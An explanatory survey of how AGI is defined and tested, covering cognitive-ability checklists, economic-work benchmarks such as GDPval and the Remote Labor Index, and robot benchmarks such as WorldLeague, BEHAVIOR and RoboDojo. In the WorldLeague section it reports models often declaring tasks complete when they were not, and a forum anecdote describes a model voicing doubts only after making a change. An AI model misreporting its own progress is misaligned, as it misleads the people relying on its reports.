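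The formula used to combine ability scores affects how far a system appears to be from AGI more than it affects which systems qualify. *A Definition of AGI* requires a score of 100%, and an average can reach 100% only if every ability does. The same systems would therefore qualify under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean, the minimum, or any weighted average that gives every ability some weight. Measured progress does depend on the formula, since the average score doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the minimum stayed the same.

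Changing the list, by contrast, can change which systems pass. A system that scores 100% on all ten original abilities is AGI by the published definition. Adding three physical abilities on which it scores zero lowers its average to 77% and its minimum to zero. No reweighting can bring the average back to 100% unless the physical abilities have zero weight.

### Human tests for machines

A different criticism is that the tests may not measure the same abilities in a machine as in a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychologists design and check such tests on a particular human population, and that the scores may lose their meaning outside it. Recalling a short list of digits is informative about a person because human working memory is small, but a language model that has the list in its input can look back at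 it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for textual working memory, but this may show little about whether they could keep track of a changing situation.

Abilities could also fit together differently in AI systems than in people. The factor g describes how test scores vary together across many people, so nobody can calculate it from one system's profile, and GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't measure it. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, propose that AGI likewise refer to what the scores of many artificial systems have in common. They conclude that the evidence so far points more to "artificial achievement" or expertise, which systems can gain through training, than to intelligence.

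*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this criticism more precise by separating three uses of a score. A score used to describe how a system did on certain tasks needs only accurate sampling and marking. A score used to measure an ability such as reasoning also needs evidence that the tasks depend on that ability in the system being tested. If a score is used to predict how the system will do elsewhere, examiners have to check the predictions against new cases. GPT-5's 57% is reasonable as a description. Hendrycks and colleagues also want it to measure ability, but they explicitly don't offer it as a direct predictor of automation.

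Hendrycks and colleagues defend their use of CHC theory mainly by pointing to its long record with humans. They also argue that testing narrow abilities one by one makes a system's weaknesses easier to detect. For example, developers often feed a model very long documents to make up for its inability to remember past sessions, a kind of workaround the paper calls "capability contortions". They recommend rephrasing the questions to catch memorised answers. These precautions help prevent some misleading scores, but they don't show that a human memory test measures memory in a language model.

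*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that taking a test's structure from an existing psychological theory stops its users from quietly dropping an ability after seeing that a favoured system is bad at it. But the paper notes that adapting the tests to machines and choosing the weights were later decisions. Leaving out five of McGrew's abilities was also a later decision, so the theory's independence from the AI debate doesn't fully protect the list from being adjusted to suit a system.

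The two DeepMind teams are more cautious about human tests. Morris and colleagues say that researchers must first check whether such tests suit computers. Burnell and colleagues expect that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI and that AI will have abilities humans lack. They also judge faculties by results, so a system's memory doesn't have to divide into short-term and long-term stores as a person's does. Their human baseline would show how people do on exactly the same tasks, but it couldn't show that people and machines use the same ability to do them. Burnell and colleagues list this problem of construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty.

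A list can also omit non-physical abilities. The LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a language model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change was a bad idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives a customer the haircut they wanted and then says it looks awful. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for monitoring one's own work or knowing when to raise a doubt. Burnell and colleagues count metacognition as one of their ten faculties, so the same model could lose marks on their list.

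### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published in 2025. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the newer GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory, when run in software that let it act as an agent, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Todd also guessed that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test.

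A system that matched GPT-5 on everything else but got full marks for storing new information would score 67% in total instead of 57%, and its lowest score would be 30%, for speed, instead of zero. Whether it got those marks might depend on how its memory worked. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searches of outside documents as workarounds, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools.

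GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much such software can matter. According to the AGI Society, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These results cover only a small part of the checklist, since Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC-style puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points. The results don't show how Astra would do on music or mental rotation, for instance.

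DeepMind's framework came out without scores for any real system, and its three sample profiles are hypothetical. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues were still working with academic researchers to build the secret tests. They considered the existing tests especially limited for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

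## Which jobs count as "economically valuable work"?

Tests of attention or memory don't show directly whether a system could do someone's job. Some definitions of AGI are therefore based on work instead of abilities. The best known is still in OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition can depend on how an examiner measures "most" and on whether physical work counts.

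*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses similar wording but requires most such work to be "at or above human level". A system that exactly equalled people at every job would be AGI by this definition, but not by the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires it to do better than people.

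### What "most" could count

Imagine an economy of four accountants, who earn $50 an hour, and six cleaners, who earn $20 an hour, all working the same number of hours. The accountants work 40% of the hours but earn 62.5% of the wages. A system that did all the accounting and none of the cleaning would do most of the work by wages but less than half by hours. If an examiner counted tasks instead, the share would depend on how finely they divided each job, since "clean the building" could be one task or twenty.

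Another problem with using wages is that AI can change them. If software did the accounting for almost nothing, spending on accounting would collapse and cleaning would make up nearly all the remaining wages. Measured by current pay, the system's share of valuable work would shrink because the system had taken over the accounting. An examiner could avoid this by using wages from an earlier year, but would have to choose the year. Measuring by wages also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

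### How much work happens at a desk

One source of evidence on desk work is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and working conditions of each occupation. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used it to estimate what share of American jobs people could do entirely from home. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day, or if handling and moving objects was very important to the job. That left 37% of jobs, which paid 46% of all wages.

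If those figures are right and physical work counts, a system with no body would do less than half of the work by either measure, even if it perfectly did every job that can be done from home. But Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations, and many of the jobs they ruled out include paperwork. If a tenth of the pay in the excluded jobs were for desk tasks, the desk share of wages would rise from 46% to about 51%.

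Classifying tasks handles these mixed jobs better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, used GPT-4o to label O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. It weighted each task by how frequent, important and relevant it was to the occupation, and called an occupation digital if digital tasks had at least 60% of the weight. It used the results to choose which occupations to include, and didn't report a digital share for the whole economy.

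The weights also don't measure hours. An occupation might have one physical task with a weight of 1 and three desk tasks with a weight of 0.6 each. The desk tasks then make up 64% of the total weight (1.8 of 2.8), so the occupation counts as digital even if its workers spend most of the day on the physical task. Registered nurses are on the final list, although much of their work involves handling patients. Their combined pay of $323 billion a year is the second highest on the list.

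These differences matter most for a system that is good at desk work but has no physical ability. Suppose it can do 80% of desk work. If desk work is two thirds of all work, the system can do 0.8 × 2/3 = 53% of the total, so it passes a test that takes "most" to mean more than half. If desk work is 60% of the total, the system can do only 48% and fails. More generally,

share of all work done = d × s + (1 − d) × p

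where d is the desk share of all work, s is the share of desk work the system can do, and p is the share of physical work it can do. When s is 80% and p is zero, desk work has to be more than 62.5% of the total for the system to pass.

| Desk share of all work | System does 80% of desk work | System does all desk work |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (Dingel and Neiman, by jobs) | 30% | 37% |
| 46% (Dingel and Neiman, by wages) | 37% | 46% |
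| 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Two thirds | 53% | 67% |

A little physical ability can also change the result. If desk work is 60% of the total, the original system would reach 52% and pass if it could also do a tenth of physical work. If "economically valuable work" means only desk work, the original system scores 80% regardless of how work is split between desk and physical jobs.

### GDPval: office tasks from 44 occupations

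GDPval excluded manual labour from its first version, and its method of choosing jobs had already removed most of it. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Together these make up about three quarters of the economy, but they don't include construction, transport or restaurants. Within each sector, they took the digital occupations with the highest total pay, usually five. For manufacturing, the list includes two kinds of engineer, buyers, shipping clerks and supervisors of production workers, but no machine operators. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of roughly $10 trillion in American wages.

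Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a report. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals grade an AI's attempt by comparing it with the human's product, without being told which is which, and either choose the better one or call it a tie.

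*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes up an insurance claim. The files include two reports by field investigators, so the fieldwork is finished before the test begins. GDPval also leaves out some desk work, including tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software, or relying heavily on knowledge that workers have never written down.

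The requests are also more complete than many real ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to an average of 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

Scores have risen quickly. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.9% for that model, a record when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it in April.

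These percentages include ties, which the charter's word "outperform" would exclude. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the professionals in 71% of comparisons, with 50% wins and 21% ties. It therefore outperformed them in only half of the comparisons, which isn't "most", as the charter requires.

A newer model doesn't always do better on this kind of work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score for the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval, where it scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model's work would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work on each task.

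GDPval also tests only part of what the charter means by "highly autonomous", because a person still has to check whether the work is good. The experts took 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, making it about 90 times faster. But a review took an expert 109 minutes, and GPT-5's version was better than the human's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version isn't better, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves only 11%. A model that won more often would save more time, but the review alone would still take over a quarter of the time the expert needed for the whole task.

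### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took their tasks from paid work that people had already done. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that require physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that is hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Of the 43 remaining categories, 23 are in the final benchmark.

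Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes the brief, the files needed to complete it and the professional's finished product. One asks for a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, and another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The benchmark excludes physical work and any project that involves dealing with a client or working in a team, such as tutoring or project management.

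Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote. In October 2025 the best system, the agent Manus, scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last is the top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and the later versions of Fable.

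The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the projects they could not assess, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above the others.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% since 2025 comes from changes to the harness rather than better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the original tests gave each model at most an hour per project and a budget of $30. The newer tests allow up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and add a second AI agent that criticises the work until the first one improves it or the money runs out. The older scores therefore probably understate what those models could have done.

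In the 2025 results, as with the accountants and cleaners, the ranking of two models depends on whether we count projects or money. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% versus 1.7%), but the projects GPT-5 completed had earned their human creators more ($1,180 versus $858, out of a total of $143,991). Grok 4 completed only one more project than GPT-5, so this is weak evidence about the two models.

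### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.5 equals or beats professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completes only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks consist entirely of desk work. If desk work were two thirds of all work and GDPval's score were typical of it, GPT-5.5 could do 57% of all work, enough to count as "most". Using the Remote Labor Index score instead, it could do only 4%. Neither benchmark is a representative sample of desk work, so neither result is a serious estimate, but switching benchmarks changes the result far more than changing the desk share did.

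The kind of work is probably a large part of the explanation. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results. For example, the Center for AI Safety shows a project that required a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional up close.

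Brand and Burnham also pointed to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. Later results make this explanation less convincing, because models' success rates on the index don't fall as projects get longer. Success rates do fall with task length on GDPval, where the models in the first study did best on tasks that took people less than two hours. Weighting each task by the hours it took people would therefore have lowered those models' GDPval scores.

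Even very high scores on both benchmarks wouldn't show that AI could take over whole jobs. The test tasks are isolated from the rest of a business, so Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. Mazeika and colleagues are more optimistic about what a perfect score would mean. They argue that calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do those people's next jobs, whereas an AI that could do all current remote work without having trained narrowly for it would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs too. That argument applies to jobs done through a computer, and neither benchmark tests whether the skills would extend to work on a building site.

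### A remote worker on trial

In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test that includes some of the desk work these benchmarks omit. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes his Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional. Both get a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. The judge might train them as call-centre operators, then have them take calls and give them feedback during the work. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

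Unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, this test can include conversations, training and changes of plan. The judge also doesn't reveal the work beforehand, so developers can't prepare for particular questions. Ng thinks this freedom makes the test a better measure of generality than a fixed benchmark, but he doesn't say how many kinds of work the judge must try. A system that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper, so a single trial would show much less than several very different ones.

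Ng deliberately limits the test to what a remote worker could do. He argues that the public understands AGI to mean a computer that is as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work, and he prefers to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The test would include a plumber's work only if the judge asked for something like an estimate or advice to a customer, whereas the repair itself might count under the charter.

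### A profit target and a separate name for physical work

AGI can also be defined by how much money it could make, without any list of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The definition mattered commercially because Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had rights to the company's technology that excluded AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The announcement didn't specify which tasks the panel should use.

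Profit is easy to count but a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. Conversely, a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. A profit target also can't settle whether physical work counts, because a company could reach $100 billion by selling software, robots or both.

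Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic effects out of their definition of AGI and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, which would make human labour economically obsolete. Unlike their definition of AGI, this one includes physical tasks. A system could therefore score 100% on their ten mental abilities and count as AGI while cleaners, nurses and roofers kept their jobs.

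Replacement AI is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, even if the charter's "work" includes physical work. It requires "almost all" tasks where the charter requires "most", and it takes cost into account. A robot that cleaned offices better than any person but cost twice as much to run would help a system meet the charter's definition, but it wouldn't make cleaners obsolete. Full automation of labour is also a separate milestone in surveys of AI researchers, and Sarma and colleagues report a median date for it decades later than for machines that can outperform people at every task.

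## How is physical ability tested, and how well do current systems do?

Definitions that count physical work, such as that of Replacement AI, are useful only if someone can test physical ability. Researchers test robots with benchmarks in simulation and on real machines. Scores on simulated housework rose quickly in 2026. But in other tests, the leading systems still failed at most tasks, including some that people completed every time using the same robot arms.

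### The parts of a robot benchmark

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a robot can put a mug on a shelf. The designers have to choose the task, the scene (the room and everything in it), the robot and its controls, the starting conditions, the success check and the number of trials. Each choice affects the score. A mug standing alone on a table is easier to pick up than one lying behind a kettle, and a robot that always starts facing the mug never has to look for it.

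The success check is harder to write than it sounds, because a mug can be on the shelf while the robot is still holding it, or can be about to roll off. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) gives exact conditions for some of its tasks. The object must stay still for half a second after the robot releases it, and the robot's hands must be empty and at least 2 cm away from it.

Many benchmarks also give partial credit, because a robot that carries the mug to the shelf and drops it has done more than one that never found it. Partial-credit scores can differ widely from success rates. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found that robot models often made real progress on difficult tasks they almost never finished.

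Simulation makes repeated testing much cheaper. For *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 attempts at simulated chores in about 20 hours on eight machines, for about $300. Their software restored a scene to its starting state in about ten seconds. In real-world tests, a person has to put everything back. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, makes this easier by overlaying a transparent picture of the correct layout on the live camera image, so that staff can line up each object. But Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that simulators don't fully reproduce the contact between objects, motor errors or sensor noise that a robot meets in the real world.

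### WorldLeague's 60 tasks

Zhou and colleagues at the National University of Singapore built WorldLeague, a benchmark of 60 simulated tasks, to measure the range of physical goals AI systems can achieve on their own. It has three tracks, each covering two kinds of task. The robot explores in WorldSeek (22 tasks), rearranges objects in WorldShape (24) and responds to changes in WorldShift (14).

| Kind of task | Example | Tasks | Completed by at least one system |
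|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Visit six rooms in a set order and collect items | 5 | 1 |
| Finding the right object | Search for a hidden object and fetch it | 17 | 5 |
| Geometry | Turn a cutting board so that it fits a narrow slot | 16 | 2 |
| Physical reasoning | Stack a board and two boxes in a stable tower | 7 | 1 |
| Memory | Work out which object has changed and deliver it | 8 | 3 |
| Constraints | Deliver an apple to a clear work area, and clear the area again if something blocks it | 6 | 4 |
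| **Total** | | **59** | **16** |

The table leaves out one geometry task, in which the robot must leave an object in the container that already holds it. A system can pass by not removing the object, and all eight systems that attempted the task passed.

Those eight are vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. They chose commands such as "grasp" or "move the base 0.40 m to the right", and a controller carried out the movement. These commands left more for the models to work out than those in Zhang and colleagues' simulated home, where a model could walk to an object and pick it up with a single command. WorldLeague also includes three vision-language-action models, which produce robot movements directly, and two world-action models, which also predict what the robot will see next.

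Each system gets an Interactive Score for its progress on a task:

I = (100 / m) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

Here m is the number of requirements, and each p is the credit for one requirement, from 0 to 1. In one task, the robot inspects nine food items before it learns which of them to deliver. It has to finish the inspection, reach the point where the request arrives, choose the right items and deliver them all. A robot that does only the first two scores 50. Physical success is stricter because the robot must meet every requirement and obey every constraint, such as leaving certain objects undisturbed.

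| System | Type | Goals achieved | Mean Interactive Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Vision-language | 13 of 60 | 28.58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Vision-language | 9 of 60 | 22.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vision-language | 8 of 60 | 20.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Vision-language | 5 of 60 | 11.86 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Vision-language | 2 of 60 | 9.08 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Vision-language-action | 3 of 59 | 8.79 |
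| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 3 of 59 | 8.11 |
| Awomo-0.5I | World-action | 2 of 59 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Vision-language | 2 of 60 | 6.31 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Vision-language | 1 of 60 | 5.47 |
| Jev-1.14.0 | Vision-language | 1 of 60 | 4.64 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | World-action | 0 of 59 | 3.81 |
| Xiaomi XR-1 | Vision-language-action | 0 of 59 | 2.82 |

Fable's performance is uneven even within physical tasks. It completed 37.5% of the memory tasks and 29% of those that involve finding an object, but none of the seven physical-reasoning tasks. Sol and Astra each completed half of the constraint tasks, while Fable completed one in six.

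Many failures came near the end of a task. In three tasks, the robot had to use a mirror to identify an object and then move it. The vision-language models got the right object to its destination in all 24 attempts, but they also put it in the required position and left it stable only once. The models often declared a task complete when it was not. They had achieved the goal in only 41 of the 279 episodes they declared complete.

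After each episode, Zhou and colleagues asked the vision-language models questions about the scene and what had happened. The models answered every question correctly in 347 episodes, but made no measurable progress on the physical task in 71.8% of those. Across all 480 episodes, they made no measurable progress in 76.3%. A model's ability to describe the scene therefore barely predicted whether it would make progress on the task.

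WorldLeague's designers checked that every goal was achievable, but the benchmark has no human score, so a score of 28.58 could be a third of what a person would get using the same controls, or more than half. The ranking at the top is also uncertain because each system tried each task only once. When Sol repeated all 60 tasks, its mean score fell only from 22.28 to 21.44, but its result changed on 11 of them, so Fable's four-task lead over Sol could shrink or grow in another run.

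### Household chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

Results are more encouraging in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in simulated housework. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, all for the same two-armed robot on wheels. Entrants get 200 recordings of people doing each task by remote control, totaling about 1,950 hours. The robot has 1.5 times the average time people took. Its score, called Q, is the share of the goal's conditions that it meets.

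The winning team in 2025 had a Q of 0.260. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that the second-placed system in 2026 reached 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of its attempts. These Q scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 contest added 50 new tasks and shortened the time limit. It is fairer to compare the two entries from Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026. On the 50 tasks common to both years, their robot model improved from 0.260 to 0.371 despite having less time.

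Their 2026 entry also used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to control the robot in 14 tasks. Astra first practised each task in the simulator, where it could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check which conditions it had met and start again. It kept notes and recipes, which the team froze before the test. Astra averaged 0.639 on the 14 tasks, against 0.108 for the team's own robot model.

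That gap overstates Astra's usual advantage, because the team chose tasks on which its own model was weak and, in most cases, Astra had already done better in trials. The simulator also paused while Astra was reasoning. A typical episode took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the events it simulated, and a real pan would have boiled over in that time. In another experiment, which He and colleagues describe, Astra used notes prepared from human demonstrations and completed 37 of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and testing averaged over 400 minutes per task.

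Even the best of these results come from robots that had been trained on the tasks. The test changed the layout of objects, but the system had 200 human examples of each chore. A high score on BEHAVIOR is therefore evidence of skill at a long list of chores, but weaker evidence that the robot could do a new one.

### Real arms and human operators

RoboDojo includes a human comparison, which WorldLeague lacks. Its real-world part has 18 tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot, including stacking bowls, hanging mugs and plugging in a charger. Chen and colleagues trained ten models to control the robots, using 100 human demonstrations of each task, and gave every model ten trials per task. Three evaluators scored each trial's recording without knowing which model had controlled the robot.

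The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of its 180 trials, or 12.8%. Human experts operated the same arms remotely and succeeded every time, so the hardware wasn't the obstacle. But each expert had over 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, so they weren't typical people.

On RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, the best of 30 models succeeded 8.8% of the time, while expert operators succeeded 76% of the time. The operators failed about a third of their attempts at the tasks that needed the most precision. A robot that scored 76% would match experts in the simulation but be well below them on the real tasks.

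The simulated tasks also tested how models cope with unfamiliar conditions. One group of tasks required skills from the training data but gave instructions the models had never seen. The highest success rate for any model was 1.67%, compared with about 80% for people. In another group, Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects, and the partial-credit score of the model with the best overall average fell from 21.98 to 1.57. *X2Real* also found that all four models it tested did worse in conditions unlike their training.

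RoboDojo's published results date from July 3, 2026, and cover specialised robot models, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do with the same arms. BEHAVIOR suggests that these general-purpose models can beat a specialised one on some tasks if they have time to practise and think.

### Why robot scores are hard to compare

Robot models are harder to compare than language models because they often can't use the same body. In WorldLeague, the vision-language models controlled one robot, while the other systems used the robots they had trained on, so the gap between Fable and GR00T reflects differences in the body and controls as well as the model. In RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded in 21.7% of trials on one robot and 3.3% on another, but each robot had its own six tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

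The harness affects scores in physical tests, as it does in desk tests, and it also determines whether time continues while the model thinks. Astra achieved 8 of 60 goals in WorldLeague, where simulated time continued while it thought, and 37 of 100 in BEHAVIOR, where it had prepared notes. The tasks also differed, so neither figure alone measures Astra's physical ability.

Success rates measured over a small number of trials are very noisy. If a robot succeeds in two of ten trials, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 6% to 51%. Averaging over 18 tasks gives a more reliable overall score, but a claim about any one task, such as hanging mugs, remains poorly supported.

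More trials take more time and money. On real robots, staff have to reset the scene and watch for accidents. Simulation removes most of that work, but general-purpose models are expensive to run. Fable cost about $27 per WorldLeague task, so one attempt at all 60 cost about $1,600, and ten attempts at each would cost about $16,000. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, found that most benchmark papers don't report comparable figures for money, working hours or robot time. They add that automation often moves the work from building tests to checking them, since someone has to verify that computer-generated tasks are solvable and that changes to the simulator haven't altered the results.

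A robot's score can depend on how the scene is set up at the start of each trial. Larchenko and colleagues found that unless the software restores the whole scene between trials, an appliance the robot opened may still be open in the next one, or a chair it moved may still be out of place. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture. Two laboratories could use the same robot, mug and instructions and still get different scores because one mounted its camera a little higher.

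Simulated rankings may not hold on real robots either. In RoboDojo's simulation, the model X-VLA succeeded about six times as often as InternVLA-A1 (6.5% against 1.1%), but on real robots it succeeded less than half as often (3.3% against 7.2%). The real tasks weren't copies of the simulated ones, so this reversal doesn't measure the simulator's error, but it does mean that a model's good rank in one setting is weak evidence that it will rank the same in the other.

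### Demonstrations and repeated trials

A video of a robot making a bed shows that the robot made the bed once, but viewers can't tell how many attempts failed, whether a person moved the pillow back between takes, or whether the robot had practised in that room. The makers of a robot that succeeds in 12.8% of its attempts at a task, π0.5's average on RoboDojo, could probably film a success in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.872¹⁰, or about 75%.

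Ten successes in a row are better evidence, but a robot that fails one time in ten would still manage that about 35% of the time. A 10% failure rate is high for a machine that handles hot drinks every morning.

Another test is whether a robot can work for long periods. *Physical AI* discusses two humanoid robot systems whose trials combined walking, grasping and other movements, and notes that such trials don't show how a robot would perform over a working shift. A two-minute trial may not reveal overheating, for example. Measuring performance over a shift would require records of breakdowns, human help, recovery and useful output.

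The November 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* ranks robots on a six-step scale from remote control (L0) to full general autonomy (L5). At L4, a robot completes long jobs in a particular domain without anyone on site to step in. The survey found no evidence of a robot working at L4 unattended for a sustained period across a broad domain. Current demonstrations mostly involve limited sets of tasks, short deployments or controlled surroundings.

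### How close is the coffee test?

None of these benchmarks includes Hall's coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes and serves a cup of coffee, but they do cover parts of it. π0.5 has cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that weren't in its training data, so an unfamiliar home is no longer an absolute barrier. A language model can easily explain the visit and ask how the householder takes their coffee.

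Finding and handling the coffee things is harder. BEHAVIOR includes a simulated task in which a robot sets up a coffee station in a kitchen. In one experiment during development, Larchenko and colleagues tested two versions of their robot model on this task, and the better one met about 37% of the task's conditions on average. Their Astra system did better on another kitchen task, cooking a brisket. It was tested in two layouts it hadn't practised on, and met every condition in one and a third of them in the other. But it had learned the task in a simulator that let it undo mistakes, which it couldn't do in a stranger's kitchen.

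The coffee test is hard partly because it is long. Suppose it has ten steps, including finding the kitchen, opening the right cupboard and filling the machine, and the robot can't recover from a failed step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the robot finishes 35% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it needs about 99% success at each step. Larchenko and colleagues found that Astra could solve every short recovery task they tried, such as grasping one object, when it had several turns. If robots can recover like that during a long task, they won't need to be as reliable at each step.

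On this evidence, a 2026 system might be able to make coffee in one favourable home, especially with no time limit. Hall's standard required making it in the vast majority of homes, and none of these results is close to meeting it.

Assembling a kit in an unfamiliar place, such as the model car in a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, looks further away. It requires making precise connections in the right order, and current systems are weak at precise connections. Before giving Astra full control, Larchenko and colleagues tried having it intervene only when their robot model got stuck. That system scored zero on all eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. In two WorldLeague tasks that require moving an object through a narrow opening, the vision-language models failed all 16 attempts. On RoboDojo's real robots, human operators plugged in the charger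 and inserted a set of tubes every time, while π0.5 never plugged in the charger and inserted the tubes only once in ten trials.

### Breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity

The "physical AGI" of *Physical AI*, a long study that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, is a standard well beyond making coffee. Such a system would solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. The study describes its ability along four dimensions:

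- breadth, the range of tasks, objects, places, tools and bodies with which the system can act effectively
- depth, how accurately, efficiently and reliably it acts within that range
- plasticity, how well it can learn or change its behaviour when what it knows isn't enough
- continuity, whether useful learning lasts and builds up from one occasion to the next

A long list of tasks can still be narrow, because many tasks with different names use the same grasp and movement, while a small change in friction can require a different technique. Plasticity depends on how efficiently a robot learns as well as whether it succeeds. If two robots learn to open a stiff drawer equally well, the one that needed five attempts is more plastic than the one that needed five hundred. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, which *Physical AI* cites.

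A single trial with the drawer also can't test continuity, because three very different robots could pass it. One might open the drawer with a technique it already has. Another might have to work out a new technique, then forget it by the next day. A third might remember the new technique, and a month later open other stiff drawers more easily without having lost its older skills.

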